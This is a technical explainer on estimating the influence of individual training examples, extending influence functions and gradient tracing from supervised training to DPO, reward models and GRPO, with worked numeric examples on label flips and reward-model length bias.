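# Influence Estimation for Preference Optimization and Reinforcement Learning

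## How do influence functions and gradient tracing work in supervised training?

Data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behavior, such as a wrong answer, a verbal tic or a drop in validation loss. The analyst first expresses the behavior as a number that depends on the model's parameters, called the target function. Typical choices are the loss on a held-out example and the log-probability of a particular response. Each training example then gets a score for its estimated contribution to that number. Developers use these scores to find mislabeled data, choose training data, and trace the source of unwanted behavior.

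The two main families of attribution methods are influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, and gradient tracing, which dates from 2020. Both are formulated for supervised training, in which a model learns from a fixed list of examples with known answers and the loss adds up its errors over the list. After supervised training, language models learn from comparisons between two responses or from scores on responses they generated. Most attribution methods for these later stages adapt the supervised formulas.

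### The leave-one-out question

The clearest definition of a training example's contribution is its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the target function when the model is retrained without that example. Measuring this directly takes one training run per example, so a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples needs 100,000 runs.

The effect of removing one example is also tiny, and two training runs on identical data give different models if their random seeds differ. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured true leave-one-out effects to evaluate methods that need less computation. Although it used only 512 training sequences, it retrained for just 50 of them. Detecting the changes in loss also required replaying the original run each time, switching off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) and raising the numerical precision.

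### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the statisticians' shortcut to modern machine learning. Instead of deleting an example, change its weight by a very small amount and use calculus. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, $\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and write $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ for the new minimizer. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

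$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon=0$. The sum contributes $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The extra term contributes $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Rearranging gives

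$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting $z$ takes away its weight of $1/n$, which means $\varepsilon=-1/n$. By the chain rule, the target function $f$ then changes by about

$$\Delta f\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side can be computed without retraining. The example gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ shows how strongly, and in which direction, $z$ would still change the trained model's parameters. It is near zero if the model already fits $z$ perfectly. The target gradient $\nabla f$ identifies the directions in parameter space that affect the behavior being studied. An example gradient orthogonal to $\nabla f$ has no effect on the target, however large it is.

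The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients and measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. A training point $z$ moves the parameters further in directions that barely raise the loss on the other points than in directions that raise it sharply. Using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang show that omitting this factor makes every training image with the same label as the test image appear helpful, although many of those images are harmful.

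Sign conventions differ between papers. The formula above gives the effect of *removing* a training example, while many papers report the effect of increasing its weight, which has the opposite sign.

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on logistic regression over handwritten digits and found that predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely for the 500 most influential training images. Logistic regression is a favorable case, though, because its loss can meet the conditions the derivation needs. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) stresses that these are a strictly convex loss and a positive-definite Hessian, and neural networks have neither.

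### Four numbers

Estimating a mean illustrates both the formula and its error. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with squared loss $\frac12(\theta-x_i)^2$, the average loss is smallest at the mean, $\hat\theta=4$. Removing the 10 moves the mean to 2, so the true leave-one-out effect is $-2$.

The gradient of the loss on the data point 10 at $\hat\theta=4$ is $4-10=-6$. The Hessian is 1, and the target function is $\theta$ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The formula gives an estimate of $\frac14\times1\times1\times(-6)=-1.5$.

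The estimate is off by 0.5 because the Hessian includes the curvature from all four points, but only three remain once the 10 is removed. Dividing $-6$ by three instead of four gives the exact change, $-2$. Equivalently, the exact minimizer moves by $6\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, but the influence function keeps only the linear term $6\varepsilon$, which gives $-1.5$ at $\varepsilon=-\frac14$.

A standard statistical correction, the one-step Newton formula, divides the estimate by one minus the example's *leverage*, its share in determining its own fit. Here the leverage is $\frac14$, so the corrected estimate is $-1.5/0.75=-2$. With 10,000 numbers instead of four, the uncorrected estimate would be off by only one part in 10,000. Single examples have more leverage than that in models with many parameters per example, so a large dataset does not by itself guarantee a small error.

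Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. The influence function is exact only for an infinitesimal reweighting, so using it to estimate the effect of a larger reweighting, a removal or a replacement is extrapolation.

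### Gradient tracing

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the retraining question and looked at the run that actually happened. Their method is TracIn. Suppose that at step $t$ the optimizer uses example $z_t$ with step size $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t).$$

If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives the change in the target function:

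$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t)\approx-\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t).$$

When $f$ is a loss, a positive dot product means that the update lowered it. Adding up the reductions over every step that used $z$ gives the score:

$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

With minibatches of $b$ examples, each example gets its own dot product divided by $b$. If each step uses one example and the change in loss is measured exactly, without the first-order approximation, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the target loss over training. The approximation was reasonably good on a small digit classifier, where Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual per-step changes in loss.

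Replaying every training step is impractical, so in practice gradient tracing sums over a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also matters. Late in training the loss is flat and the gradients are small, and in the digit experiment a single checkpoint from the middle of the run tracked the full score better than the last checkpoint.

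This quantity can differ greatly from a leave-one-out effect. In the four-number example, gradient descent on all four points from $\theta=0$ with step size 1 reaches 4 after one step, and the 10 accounts for 2.5 of that movement. The estimate then stays at 4, because at each step the 10 raises it by 1.5 and the 1, 2 and 3 together lower it by 1.5. The traced contribution of the 10 is therefore 2.5 after one step, 4 after two and 16 after ten, although the model has not changed since the first. Tracing correctly records the direction and size of each point's contribution to the updates, but it poorly estimates what would happen without the 10, because it ignores how later updates undo earlier ones.

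Carrying each push forward through the updates that follow it fixes this. In the example, each step erases the effect of the one before, so only the final push of 1.5 remains, which matches the influence-function estimate. Methods that carry pushes forward in this way for real networks are called unrolled differentiation. MAGIC, the most exact of them, backpropagates through the whole training run. SOURCE uses less compute by dividing the run into a few segments and treating gradients and curvature as constant within each.

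The influence function needs only the final model, but that model must be at a minimum of the training loss. TracIn does not require training to have converged, which Garima and colleagues consider a major advantage because deep networks rarely converge to even moderate precision. However, it needs checkpoints, small steps and the optimizer's actual update rule (the formula changes for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models). The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) distinguishes TracIn, which holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time, from earlier methods, which define influence through changes to the training set.

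Leave-one-out estimates and gradient tracing treat duplicate examples differently. If an example appears twice, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero even when the two together taught the model something. Gradient tracing gives credit to both copies. Which method is better depends on whether the analyst wants to know what deletion would do or where a behavior came from.

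### Cutting the cost for language models

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian $H$ with $p^2$ entries. For seven billion parameters, that is about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to store, let alone to invert the matrix. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix by solving iteratively for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla f$ and taking its dot product with each example's gradient. This is still slow for a large language model, and each example's gradient also has $p$ entries.

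Low-rank adapters (LoRA) shrink the problem at its source. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices added to each layer, so the gradients cover a tiny fraction of the parameters. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, built a method around this setting. They replace the Hessian by the average outer product of the example gradients $g_i$, a substitution they justify for losses that are negative log-likelihoods. They treat each layer separately and add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse. Then comes the bold step, which swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

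$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Each inverse on the right has a closed form that uses only dot products between gradients. For a network of $L$ layers with $D$ parameters each, this reduces computation from order $nD^2L+D^3L$ to order $nDL$, and memory from order $D^2$ to order $D$.

The two sides are not equal. For example, with one-dimensional gradients whose squares are 0 and 2, and $\lambda=1$, the left side is $\frac12$ and the right side is $\frac23$. Kwon and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the layer's parameter count, so the method suits small adapters. In their tests on the language model RoBERTa-large, DataInf matched the exact influence formula more closely than two other approximations did at adapter ranks 1, 2 and 4, but the match generally worsened as the rank rose.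 Because these tests compared DataInf with the formula rather than with retraining, they don't show whether the formula itself is right.

Random projection shortens the gradients instead. Multiplying each one by the same random matrix turns millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between them. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combined this with a simplification of the model. They replace the network by its straight-line approximation around the trained parameters, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Write $\phi$ for a projected gradient of the model's output, $\Phi$ for the stack of all the training examples' $\phi_i$, and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives to example $i$'s correct answer. The score for example $i$ is

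$$\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

which has the same shape as the influence function: target gradient, inverse curvature, example gradient. The leverage correction from the four-number example is absent because Park and colleagues found that it made little difference in practice. They then average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to smooth out the effect of the random seed, and set small scores to zero.

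In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation kept about 75–80% of the most influential examples. Projection caused more error. The method picked the same top example as exact computation 68% of the time with 1,350 projected dimensions and 26% of the time with 450.

### Scoring the scores

Because these methods rely on so many approximations, Park and colleagues proposed a common test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, say 100 subsets of half the data each, and measure the target function for each model. Separately, they predict each measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Because each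 prediction is a sum, interactions between examples also lower a method's score.

*Bergson*, an attribution library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, has a leaderboard. The table shows some of its October 2026 results for GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The last column shows how much the loss on a held-out query rises after retraining without the top-ranked 1% of the data, relative to deleting data at random.

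| Method | How it works | LDS | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through the whole run | 0.931 | 0.100 |
| EK-FAC with ASTRA | influence function, inverse refined iteratively | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| SOURCE | differentiates through a few segments | 0.473 | 0.071 |
| EK-FAC | influence function with a structured Hessian | 0.454 | 0.070 |
| BM25 | keyword search, no gradients | 0.220 | 0.062 |
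| Gradient cosine | angle between gradients | 0.156 | 0.021 |
| TRAK, eight models | projected gradients | 0.138 | 0.032 |

Keyword search beats two of the gradient methods on both measures. EK-FAC has half the LDS of MAGIC but achieves 70% of MAGIC's effect on the loss, so finding a few strongly influential examples is apparently easier than ranking all of them.

In supervised training, the problem these methods were designed for, scores also depend on the setup. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), the June paper that introduced the library, reported 0.983 for MAGIC and 0.257 for EK-FAC, also on GPT-2 and Wikipedia text. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used instruction-tuning data, which is closer to what developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. It reported an average LDS of 0.11 for TracIn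 and 0.18 for the best gradient method tested.

### Which losses the libraries handle

Supervised training is only the first part of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce example responses. Reward modeling uses human comparisons to train a separate model that gives any response a numerical score. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the language model generates responses and is trained toward those the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the generation, and trains on the comparisons with a "single, directly-differentiable loss" (RLHF Book, *Lecture 6*). GRPO uses generated responses again, comparing several answers to the same prompt. Its rewards often come from automatic checkers for mathematics or code, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*.

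Software support for these stages is incomplete. EleutherAI's documentation for the Bergson library lists two loss functions, cross-entropy and KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), but no DPO or reward-model loss. If the user supplies a column of rewards, the library switches to the loss of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

Quirke and colleagues present the GRPO option mainly as a way to build a target function for behavior that is easier to recognize than to specify. The method generates several responses, has another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behavior, and uses the graded responses to form the target gradient. The training examples being traced need not come from reinforcement learning. In their example, researchers traced broad misbehavior in a fine-tuned model back to its training data, and filtering out that data reduced the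 misbehavior about as much as filtering with a leading harmful-content classifier did.

dattri-LLM takes a more general route. It hooks into the backward pass, the step that computes gradients, and records each example's gradient from whatever training loop is running. Liu and colleagues show it wrapped around three unmodified trainers, one of which runs GRPO and none of which runs DPO. Nothing in the mechanism rules DPO out, although a trainer that stores the chosen and rejected responses as separate rows would leave the user to add the two gradients back together. But recording gradients is the easy part. The leave-one-out check in the same paper, where the best method reached a correlation of 0.845 on GPT-2, covered ordinary next-word training only. It does not show what a dot product of GRPO gradients means.

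### What the formulas take for granted

All the derivations above assume that the dataset is fixed before training starts, so deleting one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. This holds for DPO on a stored set of comparisons, but not for PPO or GRPO, where the model generates its own training data. Deleting an example early in a PPO or GRPO run changes the responses used in later updates.

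Influence functions and gradient tracing also assume that the loss is a sum of terms, one per example, and that each term can be computed without the other examples. Supervised fine-tuning satisfies this assumption. In preference optimization, a comparison puts two responses in a single term, so neither response has its own loss to remove. In GRPO, each response's weight in the update depends on the scores of the other responses to the same prompt, so removing one response changes the gradients of the rest.

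Unlike TracIn, the influence function also assumes that the model is at or near a minimum of its loss. This assumption is already doubtful in supervised fine-tuning, where developers often stop after an epoch or two. For models that had not reached a minimum, Koh and Liang had to use a convex approximation of the loss around the parameters where training ended. The problem is more fundamental in on-policy reinforcement learning, where each round computes its loss on newly generated responses, so there is no single fixed loss that the final model could minimize.

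## What changes when a training example is a comparison between two responses?

A preference pair holds a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The annotator records only which response is better, so there is no correct score to train either response toward. Reward models usually get around this with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

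$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $m$ is the margin. A margin of 0 means the model gives the preferred response a 50% chance of winning, and a margin of 3 means about 95%. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, which is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong winner.

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the pair's loss $\ell$:

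$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\sigma(-m)\,d,\qquad d=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The vector $d$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the margin fastest. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the opposite preference, and it scales the pair's gradient step along $d$. Substituting this gradient into the influence formula for supervised training shows that removing one of $n$ pairs changes a target function $f$ by about $-\frac1n\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}d$.

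### The same loss in DPO

DPO has no reward model to supply the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a substitute from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences: high reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model. The reference is normally the model as it stood before preference training. The best policy for this goal is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives

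$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the margin. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio that remains, the response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference. Then

$$m=\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big].$$

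The loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$, so *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as ordinary logistic prediction with a score difference as the input. The gradient is still $-\sigma(-m)\,d$, but $d$ becomes $\beta\,(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$. The frozen reference model does not contribute to $d$.

### One score for two responses

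The two responses share one loss term, so an attribution score belongs to the pair, and neither response has a leave-one-out effect of its own. An analyst can split the dot product into a chosen part and a rejected part to see how much each response contributed at one training step. But both parts are scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, which depends on both responses, and neither part predicts the result of any deletion.

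An increase in the DPO margin doesn't show how the probability of each response changed. According to *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), the margin can grow because the chosen response became more likely, because the rejected one became less likely, or because both became less likely and the rejected one fell further. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed the third case in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. In one of their runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability fell by 63.5 for the rejected responses and by 10.2 for the chosen ones.

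Replacing one response is a well-defined intervention, though. Cai and colleagues kept the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected ones. The same 14-billion-parameter model solved between 58.2% and 62.6% of held-out coding problems, depending on the source of the rejected responses. Rejected responses can therefore matter a good deal, but showing this required new training runs.

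When a training example compares two responses, whatever they share cancels out of the gradient. In DPO, a shared opening cancels exactly, because a language model's log-probability is a sum over tokens and identical openings contribute identical terms. After the responses diverge, how much cancels depends on how similar their gradients are. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a request for code that returns the largest number in a list, where the chosen response is `max(xs)`. If the rejected response is `min(xs)`, the model learns to pick the maximum. If it is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative, both responses pick the maximum, so that feature cancels and the model learns only that the zero is wrong.

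Someone trying to find the source of a trait should therefore look for pairs whose responses differ in that trait. A thousand pairs in which both responses are flattering may do little to teach a model to flatter.

### Removing a pair or flipping its label

In ordinary classification, deleting a bad example is the natural remedy. With a comparison there is an equally natural alternative, which is to swap the labels. The swap turns the margin into $-m$ and the loss into $-\log\sigma(-m)$, whose gradient is $+\sigma(m)\,d$. The change in gradient is

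$$\sigma(m)\,d-\big(-\sigma(-m)\,d\big)=d,$$

because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$. Removal withdraws a gradient that shrinks as the margin grows, while a flip changes the gradient by the whole of $d$ whatever the margin is.

| Margin | Removal, as a multiple of $d$ | Flip, as a multiple of $d$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (model agrees with label) | 0.047 | 1 | 21 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
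| −3 (model disagrees) | 0.953 | 1 | 1.05 |

For log-linear policies, in which each response has fixed features, $d$ does not change during training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this to compute, before training, how much damage each possible flip could do. One of its defenses drops the pairs with the highest potential damage, without trying to guess which labels an attacker changed. In a neural network the multiple is still 1, but $d$ changes as the parameters change.

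The table implies that ranking pairs by removal effect can miss mislabeled ones. If the model still prefers the better response despite the wrong label, the pair's margin is negative, and removing the pair has nearly the same estimated effect as flipping its label. But a large model can memorize the wrong label. The margin might then be 3, and the pair would rank near the bottom, among thousands of correctly labeled pairs that the model has also learned.

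Multiplying each removal score by $1+e^m$ converts it into a flip score with no other computation. This makes the memorized mistake's score large again, but it also enlarges the score of every well-learned correct pair, so size alone can't identify the mistakes. The analyst also needs the sign of the score, which shows whether flipping a label would lower the loss on trusted comparisons. If it would, the label is suspect. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses removal-type scores and a trusted validation set of this kind to search for biased labels. Removal and flip scores have the same sign, so the choice between them affects only the ranking.

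Blatant labeling mistakes are easier to find, but they also do the most harm. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ran simulations with flipped labels only on clear-cut comparisons, and its method's detection rate approached one as the flips became clearer. Under plain DPO, the weight on a pair rises toward 1 as its margin $m$ becomes more negative. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that a flipped pair's influence is bounded but does not fade, however implausible the label. Their alternative loss multiplies the pair's contribution by $\sigma(m)^\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$ and a margin of −3, the weight drops from 0.953 to 0.045. A mislabeled pair would then correctly get a low influence score, because it had contributed little to training.

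### The Hessian and its missing directions

The influence function also needs second derivatives. Differentiating the gradient once more gives, for one pair,

$$\nabla^2_\theta\ell=\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,dd^\top-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla^2_\theta m.$$

The loss is convex in the margin $m$ because its second derivative with respect to $m$, $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, is always positive. If the margin is linear in the parameters, $\nabla^2_\theta m$ is zero and the loss is also convex in the parameters. This is true of reward models that train only a final linear layer and, as Yang and colleagues show, of DPO with log-linear policies. In a deep network, $\nabla^2_\theta m$ is the difference between two responses' second derivatives and can have either sign, so convexity in the parameters is not guaranteed.

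Practical methods keep only the term with $dd^\top$. DataInf, which Min and colleagues use for reward models, also changes the weight on that term to $\sigma(-m)^2$ by using outer products of gradients. Both approximations are correct on average if labels occur as often as the model predicts. For example, about 5% of pairs with a margin of 3 should have the opposite label. This condition fails when a model has memorized its training labels. At a margin of 3, the outer-product weight is 0.0022, about twenty times smaller than the correct weight of 0.045.

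Even the exact Hessian may have no inverse. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all margins unchanged, and therefore the loss too. For two responses with one free score each, the Hessian is a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which sends the vector $(1,1)$ to zero. Large models have a more severe version of the problem. Each comparison adds curvature along one direction only (in the term that practical methods keep), and Min and colleagues trained 42 million adapter parameters on 15,000 comparisons. At least 41.9 million directions have no curvature at all.

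The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, as DataInf also does. This makes the matrix invertible and stops directions with very little curvature from dominating the scores. It also slightly changes what the estimate measures, because it now describes a model with a penalty on moving its parameters. Yang and colleagues find the same trade-off when they add a quadratic penalty to DPO training itself, which increases curvature but introduces a bias relative to ordinary DPO.

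Damping also affects which targets make sense. Suppose removing a pair lowers the margin between responses A and B by 0.05. If the analyst fixes B's score at zero, A's score falls by 0.05. If the analyst uses light damping instead, A's score falls by 0.025 and B's rises by 0.025. Because the effect on a raw reward depends partly on this choice, a margin or a preference loss is a safer target. In DPO, however, the absolute level of the log-probabilities matters. If both fall by the same amount, the margin doesn't change, but probability has moved to other responses, and users may notice.

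### Twenty-one votes

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B 21 times, and A wins 20 times. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(m)=\frac{20}{21}$, so the margin $m$ is $\log 20\approx3.0$. At this margin, the curvature of the summed loss is $21\times\frac{20}{21}\times\frac1{21}\approx0.95$.

| Change | Estimated change in margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one vote for A | −0.05 | −0.051 |
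| Flip one vote for A | −1.05 | −0.74 |
| Remove the vote for B | +1.00 | no finite limit |
| Flip the vote for B | +1.05 | no finite limit |

The lone vote for B has twenty times the estimated effect of a vote for A, and its actual effect is larger still. Removing it makes the votes unanimous, so a bigger margin always lowers the loss, and the margin grows until training stops or a penalty limits it. Unanimity is more typical than it looks, because many preference datasets record only one verdict per pair.

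A vote for A has a larger effect than its gradient of 0.048 suggests. If the 20 votes had split 10–10, each gradient would be 0.5, ten times larger, but removing a vote would shift the margin by about 0.1, only twice as much as removing a vote for A does here. When a model becomes confident, the curvature shrinks along with the gradients, and the inverse Hessian compensates for the smaller gradients. Methods that leave out the Hessian therefore understate the effect of well-learned pairs.

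Rankings fitted to real votes show the same sensitivity to upsets. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits one Bradley–Terry score per language model to users' votes. They used influence estimates to choose which votes to drop, then refitted the scores to check the effect. Dropping two of the 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to far weaker models, ranked 22nd and 45th. Dropping a random 1% of the votes, about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials. The top two models were nearly tied before any votes were dropped, so the change in leader reflects that small gap as well as the influence of the two votes.

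### What else moves a DPO score

The parameter $\beta$ appears twice in the gradient. As a factor in $d$, it scales all the gradients equally, so their ranking doesn't change. It also appears inside the margin, where it reorders the gradients by changing the weight on each pair. For a pair whose log-ratio difference (the bracket in the DPO margin) is 30, $\beta=0.1$ gives a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.047, while $\beta=0.01$ gives a weight of 0.43. The Hessian scales with $\beta^2$, so a damping constant that works for a reward model may be much larger than the curvature of a DPO model.

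A DPO margin measures improvement over the reference model, so the reference affects every margin even though it contributes no gradient. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 40 higher than the chosen one, and training cuts the gap to 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 3. The pair now has little weight in the gradient, although the model still assigns the rejected response a much higher probability. A low gradient weight is therefore poor evidence that the model would generate the better response.

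Longer responses tend to have larger gradients because their log-probabilities sum over more tokens. Cai and colleagues measured the average gradient of rejected responses from two small models at the start of DPO. The responses averaged about 467 and 262 tokens, and the summed gradients had norms of 3.15 and 2.12. Per token, the norms were nearly equal. Under the DPO loss, longer responses do change the parameters more, so normalizing influence scores by length would remove a real effect. SimPO, a variant that Zhang and colleagues present alongside DPO in the slides for *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, divides each log-probability by the response's length and drops the reference model, so influence scores for SimPO should include the same division. An explicit reward model usually computes its score from the last token, so length has no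 such direct effect.

The choice of checkpoint may matter most. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. If a pair reaches a margin of 3 within the first epoch, its weight falls by a factor of ten, and a gradient score from the final checkpoint misses most of the pair's effect on training. Gradient tracing over several checkpoints would capture that effect.

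Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 5,000 training pairs at the checkpoint after each epoch of DPO. They call the score an influence function, but they replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the pair's gradient and the validation gradient. This is one term of gradient tracing without its step size. It estimates how much another small step on the pair would lower the validation loss at that checkpoint, but gives little information about what would have happened if the pair had never been in the data.

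## How is a reward model's preference for length traced to specific comparisons?

Reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured correlations between reward and length of 0.55 to 0.72 on three preference datasets. On two of them, a shift to longer outputs accounted for at least 70% of the reward gained in PPO training. To find the comparisons behind this preference, an analyst first needs a target function that isolates it. The correlation is a poor target because better answers are often longer, so even a model that scored only quality would show one.

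One way to trace the preference is to estimate each training comparison's influence on the reward model's loss on a validation set in which the better response is always the shorter one. A model that favors length gets these pairs wrong, so comparisons that strengthen this preference raise the loss. Such a set is easy to build by filtering existing comparisons. But the loss also falls when the model gets better at judging quality, so a comparison's influence on it doesn't isolate the effect on length preference.

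A cleaner target is the score gap between two responses that are equally good but differ in length. Researchers usually have to create these pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model pad an answer, then rewrite the padded version as a plain one. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The models they tested preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) average the squared gap over many such pairs. Squaring keeps gaps of opposite sign from canceling and also counts a preference for short answers as a fault.

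People sometimes want the longer answer, so a gap of zero is not always the right goal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower goal for school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming wrong: verbosity alone should never make the model prefer an incorrect answer.

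### Two weights and four comparisons

Suppose a reward model has only two weights, so that a response's score is $w_q\times\text{quality}+w_\ell\times\text{length}$. The vector $d$ for a comparison is then simply the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The training set has four comparisons:

- $(1,1)$: the chosen response is better and longer.
- $(1,0)$: it is better and equally long.
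- $(0,1)$: it is equally good and longer.
- $(1,-1)$: it is better and shorter.

Training minimizes the sum of the four losses $-\log\sigma(m)$ plus a small ridge penalty, $0.05\,(w_q^2+w_\ell^2)$. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without bound, because the model can satisfy all four comparisons at once. The minimum is at $w_q\approx2.64$ and $w_\ell\approx1.07$.

Using the pairwise gradient, removing a comparison changes the weights by about $-\sigma(-m)\,H^{-1}d$. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the whole sum, penalty included, and

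$$H^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}3.36&0.88\\0.88&2.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $(0,1)$, the margin is 1.07 and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.256, so the length weight should change by $-0.256\times2.42\approx-0.62$. The table gives this estimate for each comparison, next to the true change after retraining. Instead of the length weight, the last two columns use the margin on a test pair as the target, first for a pair whose better response is shorter and then for one whose better response is longer.

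| Comparison removed | Length weight, estimated | Length weight, retrained | Concise test pair, estimated | Verbose test pair, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| $(1,0)$ | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| $(0,1)$ | −0.62 | −1.07 | +0.39 | −0.84 |
| $(1,-1)$ | +0.27 | +0.69 | −0.69 | −0.16 |

The estimates rank the comparisons correctly but understate the large effects, as expected with only four data points. Removing $(0,1)$ actually makes the length weight exactly zero, because $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ then balance.

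The comparison $(1,0)$ affects the length weight even though its responses are equally long. Removing it lowers $w_q$, which shrinks the margin on $(1,-1)$. Training then recovers part of that margin by lowering $w_\ell$. A plain dot product of gradients gives this comparison a score of zero, and a search for pairs with large length differences would also miss it.

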